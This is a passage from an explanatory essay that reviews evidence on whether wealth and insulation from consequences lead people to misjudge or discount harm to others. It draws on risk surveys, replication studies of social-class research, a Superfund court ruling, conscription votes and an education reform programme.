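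Still, a survey that measures values and beliefs together cannot show which came first. A man who thinks factories are harmless has a good reason to oppose regulating them, and he may have come to his politics that way. Egalitarian Black respondents were also more worried about the risks of abortion than egalitarian white ones, which the theory had not predicted. And the researchers did not compare rich and poor people with the same values, so they tested the cases of the owner and the driver only indirectly, by adjusting for income.

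Kahan's account nevertheless fits the evidence best of the three, and it is a problem for the argument that wealth makes people see less danger. A billionaire who dismisses the danger from his factory may be defending an identity he shares with many men of modest means, including some who live downwind of the factory, so losing his money might not change his mind.

### Where richer people worry more, and where they worry less

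In Kahan and colleagues' data, the effect of income also depended heavily on the hazard. Richer and poorer respondents were equally worried about the environment. Richer respondents were very slightly more worried about guns in some analyses, and less worried about the health risks of abortion in most. Legal abortion is a low-risk procedure, so the richer respondents judged that risk more accurately.

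Newer surveys cover far more people. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) and its companion report, *Alone together* (2026), draw on interviews that Gallup conducted with more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories in 2025. Both reports group the answers by the income of the respondent's country.

| Country income | Worried that their work could seriously harm them | Seriously harmed at work in the past two years | Call climate change a very serious threat to people in their country |
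|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 16% | 47% |
| Lower-middle | 57% | 18% | 40% |
| Upper-middle | 55% | 21% | 36% |
| High | 35% | 7% | 49% |

People in rich countries worry much less about being hurt at work, but they also get hurt much less. High-income countries had about five worried workers for every worker who reported being harmed, compared with fewer than four in low-income countries, so workers in rich countries worry more in proportion to the harm. This fits the second explanation, that people worry less when they are in less danger, as long as the question is about danger to themselves.

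Savings matter as well as national income. Among workers worldwide whose households could survive for less than a month without income, 21% had suffered serious harm at work, compared with 14% of those who could last longer. People with more savings were safer at work, perhaps because they had better jobs, so they had some reason to be less worried.

Worry about air pollution does not rise with the danger. According to Air Quality News, people in countries where fine-particle pollution is at least seven times the World Health Organization's guideline report the most harm from the air and are the least worried about it. In Pakistan, 62% of people say they are not worried. People can see a flood coming, but those who have breathed bad air since childhood may not connect it with a cough. Harm from weather is easier to recognise, and Leeds University Business School's *Feeling threatened, feeling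 ready and being ready* (2026) reports that people who have had bad experiences of it consistently see more risk, whichever country they live in.

People in rich countries were no less worried about climate change than people in poor ones. Those in the richest countries were the most likely to call it a very serious threat, followed closely by those in the poorest, while people in middle-income countries were the least likely. When "somewhat serious" answers are included, 79% were concerned in both high-income and upper-middle-income countries, 71% in lower-middle-income countries and about 67% in low-income ones.

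Comparing countries is a poor substitute for comparing people, because a person's wealth can differ from their country's, as with a cleaner in Norway or a mine owner in Chad. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2025* compares people within one country by social grade, which depends on the occupation of the household's main earner. Occupation is one part of *socioeconomic status*, a person's standing as measured by income, education and occupation, or by where they rank themselves.

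The researchers asked people how likely various emergencies were to affect their local area in the next two years, and how bad the impact would be. For all five kinds of emergency, they found no reliable difference between the top and bottom grades in how likely people thought it was. But managers and professionals expected a greater impact than people in the lowest grade from four of the five: attacks and riots, extreme weather and bad air, floods and wildfires, and outbreaks of disease. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about the rich. Managers and professionals were also more likely to have seen or heard advice on preparing for emergencies, which may have made the possible effects more vivid to them.

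Another explanation is that people with more to lose worry more about losing it. In lower-middle-income countries, Lloyd's Register Foundation found that people who rated their lives highly worried more about everyday dangers than people who were suffering, even though both groups reported about the same amount of harm. The foundation suggests that new middle classes in countries such as India and Nigeria are more aware of what they could lose. In rich countries, people who rated their lives highly worried less. Rating your life highly is not the same as having a high income, but Carmichael's interviewees, who had plenty of money and feared running out of it, resemble the worried middle classes.

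None of this is strong evidence about billionaires. There are roughly 3,000 of them among some six billion adults, so even a poll of 143,000 people would, on average, include one only about once in every fourteen rounds.

### Risk to you and risk to other people

Surveying more rich people would not help much if researchers asked them the wrong question. Suppose a town has 100 homes on a hill, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding in a given year, and 900 homes by the river, each with a 1 in 20 chance. An interviewer asks a woman on the hill how likely a flood is to damage her home this year, and she correctly answers "1 in 1,000".

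The interviewer can't tell from her answer how risky she thinks it is to live by the river. She may know that the risk there is 1 in 20, or she may believe it is 1 in 500 and vote against a flood wall for that reason. A survey of the whole town would find that people on the hill worried less, and all of them could be correct about their own risk. To find out whether she misjudges the danger to other people, the interviewer has to ask her about that danger.

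The questions about being harmed at work or by the air all concern "you", so they cannot show whether rich people underestimate dangers to others. Flynn and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking about risks to the American public, but people who answer a question about the public may still be thinking mostly of themselves. Satterfield and colleagues asked people to rate some of the same hazards for "you and your family" and found a similar pattern, which we would expect if people answered both questions from the same general feeling.

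Asking people to rate a risk as "slight", "moderate" or "high" also makes it hard to tell how likely they think the harm is from how much it alarms them. The average home in the flood-prone town has about a 1 in 22 chance of flooding each year. If the woman on the hill calls the risk to the town "slight", she may mistakenly think the chance is much lower than that, or she may know the figure and not find it alarming, possibly out of indifference. Asking her how many of the 1,000 homes will flood in an average year would show whether she underestimates the risk, since the right answer is about 45.

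Even questions about other people can leave out those in the most danger. The climate question in *Alone together* is about "the people in this country", but the report cites an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that climate change already damages average welfare about five times as much in low-income countries as in high-income ones. A German who correctly thinks Germany will cope could be badly wrong about Chad, and their answer would not show it.

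The same poll includes one question about other people whose answer researchers can check. Lloyd's Register Foundation asked people how serious a threat most others in their country considered climate change to be. In high-income countries, 49% thought it very serious themselves, but only 20% thought most of their compatriots did. The gap was at least 40 points in the United States and Portugal, and much smaller in poorer countries. People in rich countries therefore underestimate how worried others are. To learn whether they also underestimate how much others are harmed, researchers would have to ask for numbers they could check against hospital or insurance records.

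## Harm to others: concern and conduct

The woman on the hill may know exactly how often the homes by the river flood and still vote against a flood wall. Her vote may depend on how much she cares about the people by the river and whether she will have to help pay for their repairs. Psychologists have studied concern for others mainly by comparing people of higher and lower social class. Economists have studied conduct by looking at cases where a court ruling or an accident of birth changed who would bear a cost.

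### Expensive cars at a crossing

The idea that privileged people behave worse became famous through *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012), which reported seven studies. In the best known, two observers hid near a San Francisco junction with stop signs on every side. According to *Scientists Watch Cars at an Intersection, Make Grand Claims About Greed* (Greenwood, 2012), they watched for three hours on each of two Fridays in June 2011. They graded cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance, and noted which drivers went before their turn. About 34 of the 274 drivers did, and the odds rose by about 43% with each step up the scale. At a pedestrian crossing where a team member was waiting to cross, 35% of 152 drivers failed to stop, and drivers of higher-graded cars were again the worse offenders.

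The pedestrian crossing is a better example of an externality than the junction, because a driver who cuts in at a junction may damage their own car, while one who hits a pedestrian does nearly all the harm to someone else.

Neither result was strong. The margin of error on the 43% ran from about a 1% increase in the odds to a doubling. At the crossing, only five cars were in the lowest grade and 13 in the highest. The people who graded the cars also recorded the driving, so an observer who expected Mercedes drivers to behave badly may have seen more bad behaviour. A car is also a rough guide to its owner's wealth, since some people borrow heavily to drive an expensive one.

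The other five studies used questionnaires and small games. In one, people ranked themselves on a social ladder and then imagined hiring someone for a job that would soon disappear. Those who ranked themselves higher said they were less likely to tell the candidate the truth. In another, people reported the total of several dice rolled by a computer, believing that a higher total would improve their chances of a cash prize. The dice always added up to 12, but people who ranked themselves higher tended to report larger totals.

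Only one of the seven studies changed people's sense of their status instead of measuring it. Some participants compared themselves with the poorest and least educated people, which made them feel higher in status, while others compared themselves with the richest and best educated. The experimenter then offered them sweets from a jar supposedly meant for children in a nearby laboratory. Those who felt higher in status took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60. The experiment changed how participants saw their status for a few minutes but did not change their wealth.

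Piff and colleagues attributed their results partly to greed, which higher-ranking people were more inclined to see as justified. They also suggested that people with money may behave badly because they can deal with the "downstream costs". This second explanation is the argument that wealth shields people from consequences, but none of their seven studies tested it.

Later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the results. Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both driving studies with samples large enough to detect the effect. They preregistered their plans, filing them before collecting the data so that they could not choose an analysis afterwards to suit the results. They found no evidence that people of higher status behaved worse.

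FORRT's public record of replications, in its entry *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, lists three attempts to repeat parts of the 2012 paper. Two failed and one had mixed results. The mixed one, *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* (Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017), concerns the study in which people of lower rank became as unethical as those of higher rank after listing the benefits of greed. This effect of greed disappeared when Balakrishnan and colleagues combined their results with the original ones.

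In six of the original paper's seven studies, chance alone would produce a main result that strong between one and five times in a hundred. Studies of a real effect usually give clearer results if they include enough people, so this pattern was a warning sign.

### Who helps more

Many more studies have examined *prosocial* behaviour, which includes giving, sharing, volunteering and cooperating. *Social class and prosociality* (2025), by Wu, Balliet and colleagues, combined 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies and found that people of higher class were slightly more prosocial. The correlation was 0.065, where 1 would be a perfect link. If we divided a population in half by class, roughly 52% of the upper half would be more prosocial than the typical person, compared with 48% of the lower half.

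This is the opposite of what Piff and colleagues reported, but it does not show that people with more money care more. On the logarithmic scale from the coin toss, giving $1,000 is as small a loss to someone with $10 million as giving $12 is to someone with $120,000. If the two cared equally about strangers, the richer one should give far more. Richer people could therefore care less about strangers even if the link between class and helping is very small.

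Social class correlated more strongly with help that used up real money, time or other resources (0.079) than with intentions to help (0.039). This fits the idea that people of different classes differ more in their means to help than in their desire to. In a statement from their institute, *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025), the researchers suggest that higher and lower classes may be about equally prosocial in their basic goals.

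People of higher class may help partly to be seen helping. The correlation between class and prosocial behaviour was 0.065 when others could observe the behaviour and 0.016 when they could not, although few studies made this comparison. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, adds that most of the research comes from rich Western countries and that much of it cannot establish causation.

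Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, reanalysed part of the same data, covering about 680,000 people. They kept only studies that measured real behaviour and used objective indicators of class, such as income or education. They separated helping someone face to face from helping at a distance, for example by donating to charity.

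| Correlation between class and helping | Face to face | At a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Helping costs money | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Helping costs no money | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Stark and colleagues found that class made almost no difference to help given in person. They had expected people of lower class to be more willing to give it, because such people are more used to depending on others. People of higher class helped more when they did not meet the person who benefited.

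Wealthy people's attitude to strangers matters because most of the people a factory or an investment fund harms are strangers to its owner. Their giving to strangers seems to show concern rather than indifference. But a person can give money to strangers and still make money at their expense. The factory owner in the dye example could pay for a new wing at the village clinic and still not build the treatment plant.

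Researchers also disagree about whether richer people give a larger share of their income. Piff and colleagues cited survey data in which higher-class households gave a smaller share. According to Stark and colleagues, a 2015 study by Korndörfer and co-authors found that richer households gave a larger share once households that gave nothing were included. Both could be right, as an invented example shows. If 30 of 100 poorer households give 4% of their income, 80 of 100 richer households give 2.5%, and the rest give nothing, the poorer givers give a larger share than the richer givers. But the average across all households is 1.2% for the poorer group and 2% for the richer group.

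### Thirty-five hypotheses in four countries

The most thorough check on this research is *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025). Batruch and colleagues took 35 hypotheses from 22 earlier studies, half of which had fewer than about 215 participants, and tested them on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. They preregistered their plans after asking the original researchers to comment on them. About half of the effects replicated, ranging from 56% in the United States to 41% in India.

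The results most relevant to wealth and harm were these:

| Hypothesis about people of higher class | United States | France | Switzerland | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel more in control of their lives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opposite |
| Score higher on narcissism | Yes | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| Feel entitled to more than others | Yes | Yes | Opposite | Yes |
| Are less averse to financial risk | Yes | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
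| Feel less compassion | Yes, very slightly | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Are more willing to deceive a job candidate | Opposite | Opposite | No clear difference | Opposite |
| Are more inclined to cheat for themselves than for others | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Are less generous in private than in public | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

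Several other hypotheses were supported in most of the countries. People of higher class had higher self-esteem, pursued their goals more persistently and looked down more on people with little education. But none of the three hypotheses about behaviour was supported, including the one tested with the imaginary job interview from the 2012 paper. In three of the four countries, people of higher class were a little less willing to deceive the candidate. Because the interview was imaginary, this result, like the original study's, shows only what people thought they would do, or wanted to appear to do.

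Higher-class people therefore had a higher opinion of themselves but did not behave worse in these tests. Batruch and colleagues conclude that higher-class people seem more oriented towards both themselves and others, which contradicts theories that attention to oneself comes at the expense of others.

Even the results on entitlement and narcissism may have little to do with money. The researchers measured class in nine ways, none of which was wealth, and the effects were smaller for objective measures such as income and education than for subjective ones such as a ladder on which people ranked themselves. Narcissistic people may place themselves higher on the ladder whatever they earn, which would create a link between rank and narcissism.

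Batruch and colleagues also tested whether class affects people's willingness to harm someone for the sake of others. They used the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one. They could test this only in the United States and India, and in both countries people of higher class were more willing to make the sacrifice. This doesn't necessarily mean they cared less, because a person who counts every life equally might choose the same. But such a person has to estimate the harms and benefits correctly. A factory owner who thinks cheap cloth for millions outweighs a few rashes in the village will do serious harm if the rashes turn out to be cancer.

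### How business students divide other people's money

In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) asked 271 MBA students at Cornell, an Ivy League university, to divide money between pairs of strangers. Unlike most people in these surveys, the students might go on to run large companies.

The strangers were online workers who had spent five minutes encoding messages. One worker in each pair won $6 and the other got nothing. In some pairs the winner had encoded more messages, and in others a coin toss had picked the winner. Each student could then move any amount of the $6 from the winner to the loser. The researchers carried out one of each student's decisions with real money. The students gained nothing either way, so their choices reflected their views about fairness rather than greed.

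Preuss and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure the inequality that remained. Here, the coefficient is 0 if both workers get $3 and 1 if the winner keeps everything. The table converts their average coefficients into the approximate amount that went to the loser.

| Loser's share of the $6 | Coin toss decided | Performance decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell MBA students | $1.70 | $1.20 |
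| General American public, four surveys | $2.10 | $1.30 |
| Richest 5% of Americans by income or wealth, one survey | $2.20 | $1.40 |

The students left more inequality in place than the public did, especially when it was due to luck. But the results were inconsistent across the four surveys, and when a coin toss had decided the outcome, the students differed clearly from the public in only two.

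The bottom row makes it doubtful that money explains the difference. People in the richest 5% accepted more inequality than other Americans in the same survey, but they still shared out the coin-toss winnings more equally than the MBA students did. Business owners' choices were closer to the students'. So the students' choices may have more to do with business than with wealth, either because business schools teach people to accept inequality or because they attract people who already do. Preuss and colleagues cannot tell which. Undergraduates at Cornell's business school made similar choices, so if teaching is responsible, it must take effect early.

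The largest difference appeared when moving money wasted some of it. In a third version, a coin toss again decided the winner, but each dollar taken from the winner gave the loser only 50 cents. The Gini coefficient rose by 0.21 among the students and by only 0.01 in a comparable survey of the public. Some of the students' rise is arithmetic, because taking $2 from the winner would normally leave the workers with $4 and $2, but here it leaves them with $4 and $1, which is more unequal. The public faced the same arithmetic, so they must have taken more from the winners to make up for the waste. Americans with household incomes above $100,000 behaved more like the students, so a preference for avoiding waste may be connected with money after all.

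Someone who cares more about avoiding waste than about who gets what might accept serious harm to a few people if the total gain were large enough. He would have weighed the harm and judged the gain worth it, rather than ignoring or underestimating the harm. The experiment can tell us little more about this, because a worker who loses a coin toss misses a windfall but isn't harmed.

### What changes when someone else pays

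Changing only who pays for the harm, while keeping the decision and the harm the same, is a simpler test than comparing the characters of rich and poor people.

In the river case, *H* was the owner's estimate of the harm and *w* the weight he gave to other people's losses. Let *s* be the share of the harm that he has to pay for. The cost he takes into account is then

*H* × [*s* + *w* × (1 − *s*)]

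If *w* is 1, this equals *H*, whatever *s* is. An owner who cares about the villagers' losses as much as his own will make the same decision whether he or they pay for the damage. If *w* is 0.2 and he correctly estimates the harm at $500,000, he counts only $100,000 of it when he pays nothing, so he refuses to build the $200,000 treatment plant. He will build it if he has to pay for more than a quarter of the damage.

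So if people change their conduct when only *s* changes, they probably give less weight to other people's losses than to their own. Alternatively, having to pay may have changed their estimate of the harm, perhaps by making them look into it.

### A court ruling on toxic waste

In 1998 the US Supreme Court changed who would pay to clean up some toxic waste. Congress had passed the Superfund law in 1980, after chemicals leaked from an old industrial landfill at Love Canal in Niagara Falls. It lets the Environmental Protection Agency make polluters pay for a cleanup even after a site has closed. The average cleanup costs $43 million, which can bankrupt the company responsible. If that company is a subsidiary, the agency may then try to collect from its parent company.

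Limited liability normally protects a parent company like any other shareholder. But before 1998, federal appeals courts in some regions made parents pay for a subsidiary's pollution if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected these tests. After that, parents usually had to pay only if they had run the polluting plant themselves or had abused the subsidiary's separate legal status, for example to commit fraud.

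Courts in other regions already protected parents, so the ruling changed little there. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses this difference to study plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003. About half of the plants were in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection. The paper compares these with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. For example, a company with plants in California and Texas gained protection in California but already had it in Texas.

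In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants increased the toxic chemicals they released into the ground by 5 to 9% relative to the others. For a plant releasing the average amount of a chemical, 43,000 pounds a year, that would mean roughly 2,000 to 4,000 pounds more each year.

The plants made 15 to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. Plants reported such changes for only about 5% of chemicals in a given year, so the drop was less than one percentage point. They were not making more goods, since neither output nor employment changed noticeably. Investors seem to have expected parent companies to benefit, since shares in those with the most at stake rose by about 1% more than expected around the time the Supreme Court heard the case.

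In a summary for Oxford University's law faculty, Akey and Appel add that releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals. If managers had cared about people living nearby and relaxed controls only where they thought it safe, we would expect a smaller rise for the harmful chemicals.

The study measures pounds of waste, not illnesses, and some of that waste went into landfills and underground wells from which it may never escape. The figures come from the plants' own reports, although an official audit found that they were within 3% of the auditors' estimates in most industries. The agency may also have become less keen to pursue nearly bankrupt subsidiaries once it could no longer collect from their parents, so some plants may have been responding to weaker enforcement as well as to their parents' new protection.

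The ruling did not change how dangerous the chemicals were or how close people lived to them, so managers had no new reason to think that their waste did less harm. They had probably been preventing pollution partly to save the parent company money, and did less of it when there was less money to save. They might also have stopped paying for tests because they had less reason to want the results, but in that case the protection would have caused their ignorance.

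### Legislators with sons of draft age

Critics of insulated decision-makers often cite politicians who vote to send other people's children to war. The economist Eoin McGuirk and two colleagues tested whether it matters that the children are other people's. According to Tufts Now, the news service of McGuirk's university, they linked the votes of American senators and representatives on conscription, across four twentieth-century wars, to census records of the legislators' children. They then compared legislators who had a son of draft age with those who had a daughter of the same age.

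The two groups were at the same stage of life, and a child's sex is close to random. Any difference in their votes should therefore come from having a son who could be drafted.

On average, legislators voted for conscription about 58% of the time. Having a draft-age son lowered this by 7 to 11 percentage points, which would bring it to between 47% and 51%. That is enough to decide a close vote, although most legislators presumably voted as they would have anyway.

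Once a legislator's son became too old for the draft, the father's support for conscription returned to its earlier level. A father might have opposed conscription because his son had helped him estimate the harm of war better, rather than just care about it more, perhaps through meeting the son's friends in uniform or reading the casualty lists more closely. But he would have kept that knowledge after his son passed draft age, so McGuirk's explanation, that legislators were responding to their private interests, is more convincing. The return to earlier levels of support also answers the objection that raising a boy might change a person's politics in some general way, since the boy was still his son.

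The danger may simply have been more vivid to these fathers while it lasted. The votes cannot show whether that is so, or which group of legislators judged the wars better.

### Where the cost falls

The evidence that people act differently depending on who will bear the consequences is much stronger than the evidence that rich people have worse characters. In the studies of character, some replications failed, and other work found a slight link in the opposite direction or a sense of entitlement that did not lead to more lying. Companies and politicians, however, changed what they did when a court or the sex of a child changed who would suffer. New England bankers' risk-taking also depended on whether creditors could reach their wives' money. None of these people needed an unusual character to act this way. A poor man who became the manager of a newly protected plant would have had the same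 reason to put off buying new equipment.

This supports part of the third premise, that people tend to give less weight to harm they do not suffer themselves. It gives less support to the claim that they misjudge how large the harm is, because McGuirk's team did not ask legislators how many soldiers they expected to die, and Akey and Appel did not ask managers how many neighbours they expected to fall ill.

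Neither study measured anyone's personal wealth either. The pollution study contains a hint that wealth can reduce harm to others. Much of the extra pollution came from subsidiaries in poor financial health, which were most likely to need the new protection, and from parent companies that were close to financial distress or already had environmental debts. These companies had too small a financial buffer, and they seem to have cut costs in ways that harmed their neighbours because they needed the money. A rich parent company with a reputation to protect had less reason to do so.

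Wealth could still have the same effect as the ruling if it makes a loss too small for a rich person to notice. Researchers could test this with McGuirk's method if they knew how rich each legislator was. A rich father might have been able to keep his son out of danger by other means, such as finding him a safe posting. If so, having a son of draft age should have changed the votes of rich legislators less than those of legislators who had only their salaries.

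## Why insulated people might overrate simple fixes

The argument's fourth premise is that people protected from failure by their wealth put too much faith in simple fixes. Some simple measures do work. Standing water, open windows and a distant clinic all make malaria worse in a poor village, but nearly every patient catches it from a mosquito, usually at night. A bed net works because it interrupts this step, which all the other causes depend on. A child who cannot read, however, may need several of glasses, breakfast, a quieter home and a better teacher, and providing one does not meet the other needs. A single measure is a simple fix, in the sense meant here, when its backers offer it as the solution to a problem that has several separate causes.

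A measure can do some good and still be overrated. Free glasses would help some children learn to read, but a donor who expected them to end illiteracy would be badly wrong. The question is therefore whether backers who are protected from failure overestimate what a measure will achieve by more than other backers do.

### From insulation to overrating

Suppose a donor offers to pay for a traffic scheme in a town where he does not live. Making the high street one-way would save 1,000 drivers four minutes a day each, or 4,000 minutes in all. It would also send lorries down the side streets and delay 300 residents by ten minutes a day each, or 3,000 minutes in all, so the net gain would be 1,000 minutes a day. The donor gets a report on the high street but hears nothing from the residents of the side streets, so he thinks the gain is 4,000 minutes.

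A more complicated scheme, with new lights and a weight limit on the side streets, would save each driver three minutes and delay each resident by two. Its net gain is 2,400 minutes, so it is much better than the simpler plan. The donor thinks it is worse because he sees only the drivers' gain, which falls from 4,000 minutes to 3,000. This could explain why people who don't see side effects would prefer simple remedies in particular, instead of overrating everything they pay for. Planners often add complications to protect people, and the additions look like waste to a donor who has never heard from those people.

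A council engineer on an ordinary salary could make the donor's mistake if he lived across town and never asked the residents. But wealth makes it easier to live somewhere else and to build the scheme.

People may also overrate their remedies because they mistake success in one field for skill in every field, as Henry Ford may have done in the Amazon. This mistake requires success but not a fortune. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel prizes and then spent years promoting large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer, although trials at the Mayo Clinic found that it did not help cancer patients. If success is what misleads people, heirs, who have a fortune without the early success, should trust their own schemes less than founders do.

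In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott blamed distance for officials' faith in simple fixes. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to replace mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because officials wanted timber they could count and sell. They also cleared the undergrowth and dead wood. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second often grew poorly, partly because the clearing had impoverished the soil. Timber losses could reach 20 to 30%. Spruce takes about eighty years to mature, so the officials who ordered the planting died before the problem was obvious.

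Scott's planners were salaried officials, so distance and power were enough to make them overrate simple fixes, even without wealth. His worst cases, such as Soviet collective farms, also needed a state strong enough to impose its plan and a population too weak to resist. Scott adds that big companies simplify as eagerly as states do, but that their simplifications have to be profitable. Someone rich who turns from business to philanthropy loses that check, because they can keep funding a scheme that never makes a profit.

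The writer Rob Henderson, who grew up in foster care and went on to Yale, has a different explanation. He uses the term *luxury beliefs* for opinions that give well-off people status and do them little harm, but often harm poorer people. One of his examples is the call to defund the police, which is safer to support from a neighbourhood with little crime.

Almost everyone loses very little by believing something foolish about public policy. Suppose a bus driver supports a housing policy that would cost him $5,000 a year, and his vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the matter. On average, his mistake costs him five cents a year, so he has almost no selfish reason to study the policy. A donor might be able to get the same policy adopted with one large gift, but if he owns his home, he may lose nothing when it fails. He doesn't have much selfish reason to study it either, and his mistake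 matters far more because of his power.

### Class and overconfidence

In *The Social Advantage of Miscalibrated Individuals*, Belmi, Neale and colleagues (2019) tested whether people of higher social class show *overplacement*, which means believing that you rank higher than you do.

In a study of 150,949 small-business owners in Mexico who were applying for loans, each owner played a memory game on a tablet and then guessed their rank among all the applicants, from 1 at the bottom to 100 at the top. The average guess was 82, but the average rank was about 51. The owners had also placed themselves on a ladder representing Mexican society, and those who chose a higher rung were more overconfident about the game.

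The results for business revenue and education depended on how the researchers scored overconfidence. Suppose one owner ranks 50th and guesses 85, while another ranks 95th and guesses 99. If we subtract rank from guess, the first is overconfident by 35 places and the second by only four, but the second had little room to guess higher. Another method compares each owner's guess with the typical guess of owners with the same rank. In the Mexican data, that was about 81 for owners ranked 50th and about 88 for those ranked 95th, so the first owner is overconfident by about four places and the second by about 11.

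Owners with more revenue or education were less overconfident than the others when overconfidence was measured by subtraction, but slightly more overconfident when it was measured by the other method. Belmi and colleagues distrust subtraction here because more than a fifth of the owners had perfect scores.

They then ran a preregistered study of 1,000 Americans, using a trivia quiz on which people of higher class did no better. This time both methods showed that people of higher class were more overconfident, but the link with household income was weak. The method that compares people with equal scores gave a correlation of 0.08 for income and 0.18 for the ladder.

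As with narcissism, the link with the ladder may have little to do with money, because people rank themselves both on the ladder and when they guess about the quiz. The samples also included hardly any rich people. The Mexican owners, for example, typically wanted to borrow about $800.

Belmi and colleagues attribute the link to a desire for status, which was stronger among people of higher class and was associated with more overconfidence. According to FORRT's *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, Mayiwar and colleagues have since confirmed that people who want status more tend to be more overconfident. This explanation does not depend on being protected from the consequences of failure, so an ambitious person with no savings could be just as overconfident.

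Overconfidence may also help people rise. In a final study, judges who watched students in mock job interviews tended to rate the overconfident ones as more competent and more worth hiring. If employers and investors make the same mistake, some people at the top will be there because they were already overconfident, and losing their money would not change that trait.

### Feeling powerful

Psychologists have also run experiments that try to change how much power people feel they have. Nathanael Fast and colleagues ran five, published as *Power and overconfident decision making* (2012). In some, people recalled a time when they had held power, and in another, the researchers gave them high- or low-power roles. Those who felt powerful made more overconfident decisions and lost money as a result. In the earlier experiments of *Illusory Control*, feeling powerful also led people to think they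 could control outcomes beyond their reach.

People who believe they control events could easily overrate a remedy. But the people in the 2012 experiments were overconfident even though they bore the losses from their own mistakes. If the results are right, power makes people overconfident even when they stand to lose, so giving a powerful person a stake in the outcome might not be enough to prevent this.

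Other researchers have had trouble with experiments of this type. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* records that a large replication project found no sign that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view, one of the best-known findings in the field. In the first two studies of *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, two common methods of making people feel powerful did not noticeably work. Lammers and his co-authors reply that the memory task works on people who can easily recall having had power, which might explain why it fails with some groups. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove.

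Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, asked participants, mostly German students, to imagine either choosing a flatmate for their large apartment or badly needing a room in an unattractive one. All participants then rated how well they understood various things on a seven-point scale and wrote explanations, which judges marked. On everyday procedures such as tying a tie or cooking pasta, participants who felt powerful rated themselves 4.4, but the judges gave them 3.9. The others rated themselves 4.2, and the judges also gave them 4.2.

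This supports Fast's finding, although Körner and colleagues had not planned the comparison with the judges. They were more interested in another kind of mistake, closer to what the fourth premise describes.

### Explaining how a policy works

Most people think they know how a zip or a flushing toilet works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. If people have the same illusion about schools or taxes, they will think a remedy is simple because they have never tried to work through it step by step.

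Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a carbon cap-and-trade scheme. Each person then had to explain how two of the policies would work. Afterwards, their average rating of their understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Their opinions also became slightly more moderate, moving from 1.41 to 1.28 points from the middle of the scale.

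In a second experiment, Fernbach and colleagues asked some people to give reasons for their opinion instead of explaining how the policy worked. Giving reasons reduced their confidence in their understanding much less than explaining did. Someone can support a flat tax because it seems fair without knowing what it would do to government revenue.

FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists two attempts to replicate the effect on opinions, and both failed. In the first, people again admitted that they understood less than they had thought, but they kept their opinions. In the second, people who had described their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions. Asking a donor to explain his plan may therefore make him humbler about what he knows without making him less keen on the plan.

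The researchers did not study the rich separately, so these experiments give no evidence that the illusion is worse among them. Körner and colleagues tested whether it is worse among people who feel powerful. They found that it was slightly worse in their first study, but found no reliable effect in the next two. Across all three, the correlation between power and the illusion was only 0.07. Powerful people seem to overrate themselves somewhat, but they overrate their understanding of how things work about as much as everyone else does.

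### Paying for better teachers

One of the six policies in Fernbach's experiment was merit pay for teachers, and people's opinions on it hardly changed. Bill Gates's foundation was already funding a large programme based partly on merit pay at the time. In a TED talk in February 2009, Gates said that the gap in test results between the United States and Asia would disappear if every American pupil had a teacher from the top quarter of the profession for two years.

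*Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) evaluated the programme for the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research. The programme ran from 2009 to 2016 in three school districts, based in Tampa, Memphis and Pittsburgh, and in four organisations that ran charter schools. Each site was to rate its teachers by watching them teach and measuring how much their pupils' test scores improved, then use the ratings to decide whom to hire, train, promote, reward and dismiss. The foundation expected this to improve teaching and, as a result, pupils' results, above all for those from poor minority families.

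A shorter account by the same team, Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated*, describes how far each step got:

| What the plan required | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rate teachers and identify the weak ones | All seven sites rated their teachers, but by the end most of them classed only 1–2% as ineffective |
| Remove weak teachers | Weak teachers became more likely to leave, but sites dismissed only about 1% of teachers for poor performance in 2015–16 |
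| Keep the best with higher pay and new roles | The best teachers were no more likely to stay than before |
| Train teachers according to their ratings | Sites struggled to match training to each teacher's needs |
| Give poor minority pupils better teachers | These pupils' access to good teaching did not improve |
| Raise test scores and graduation rates | Results were much the same as at similar schools outside the programme |

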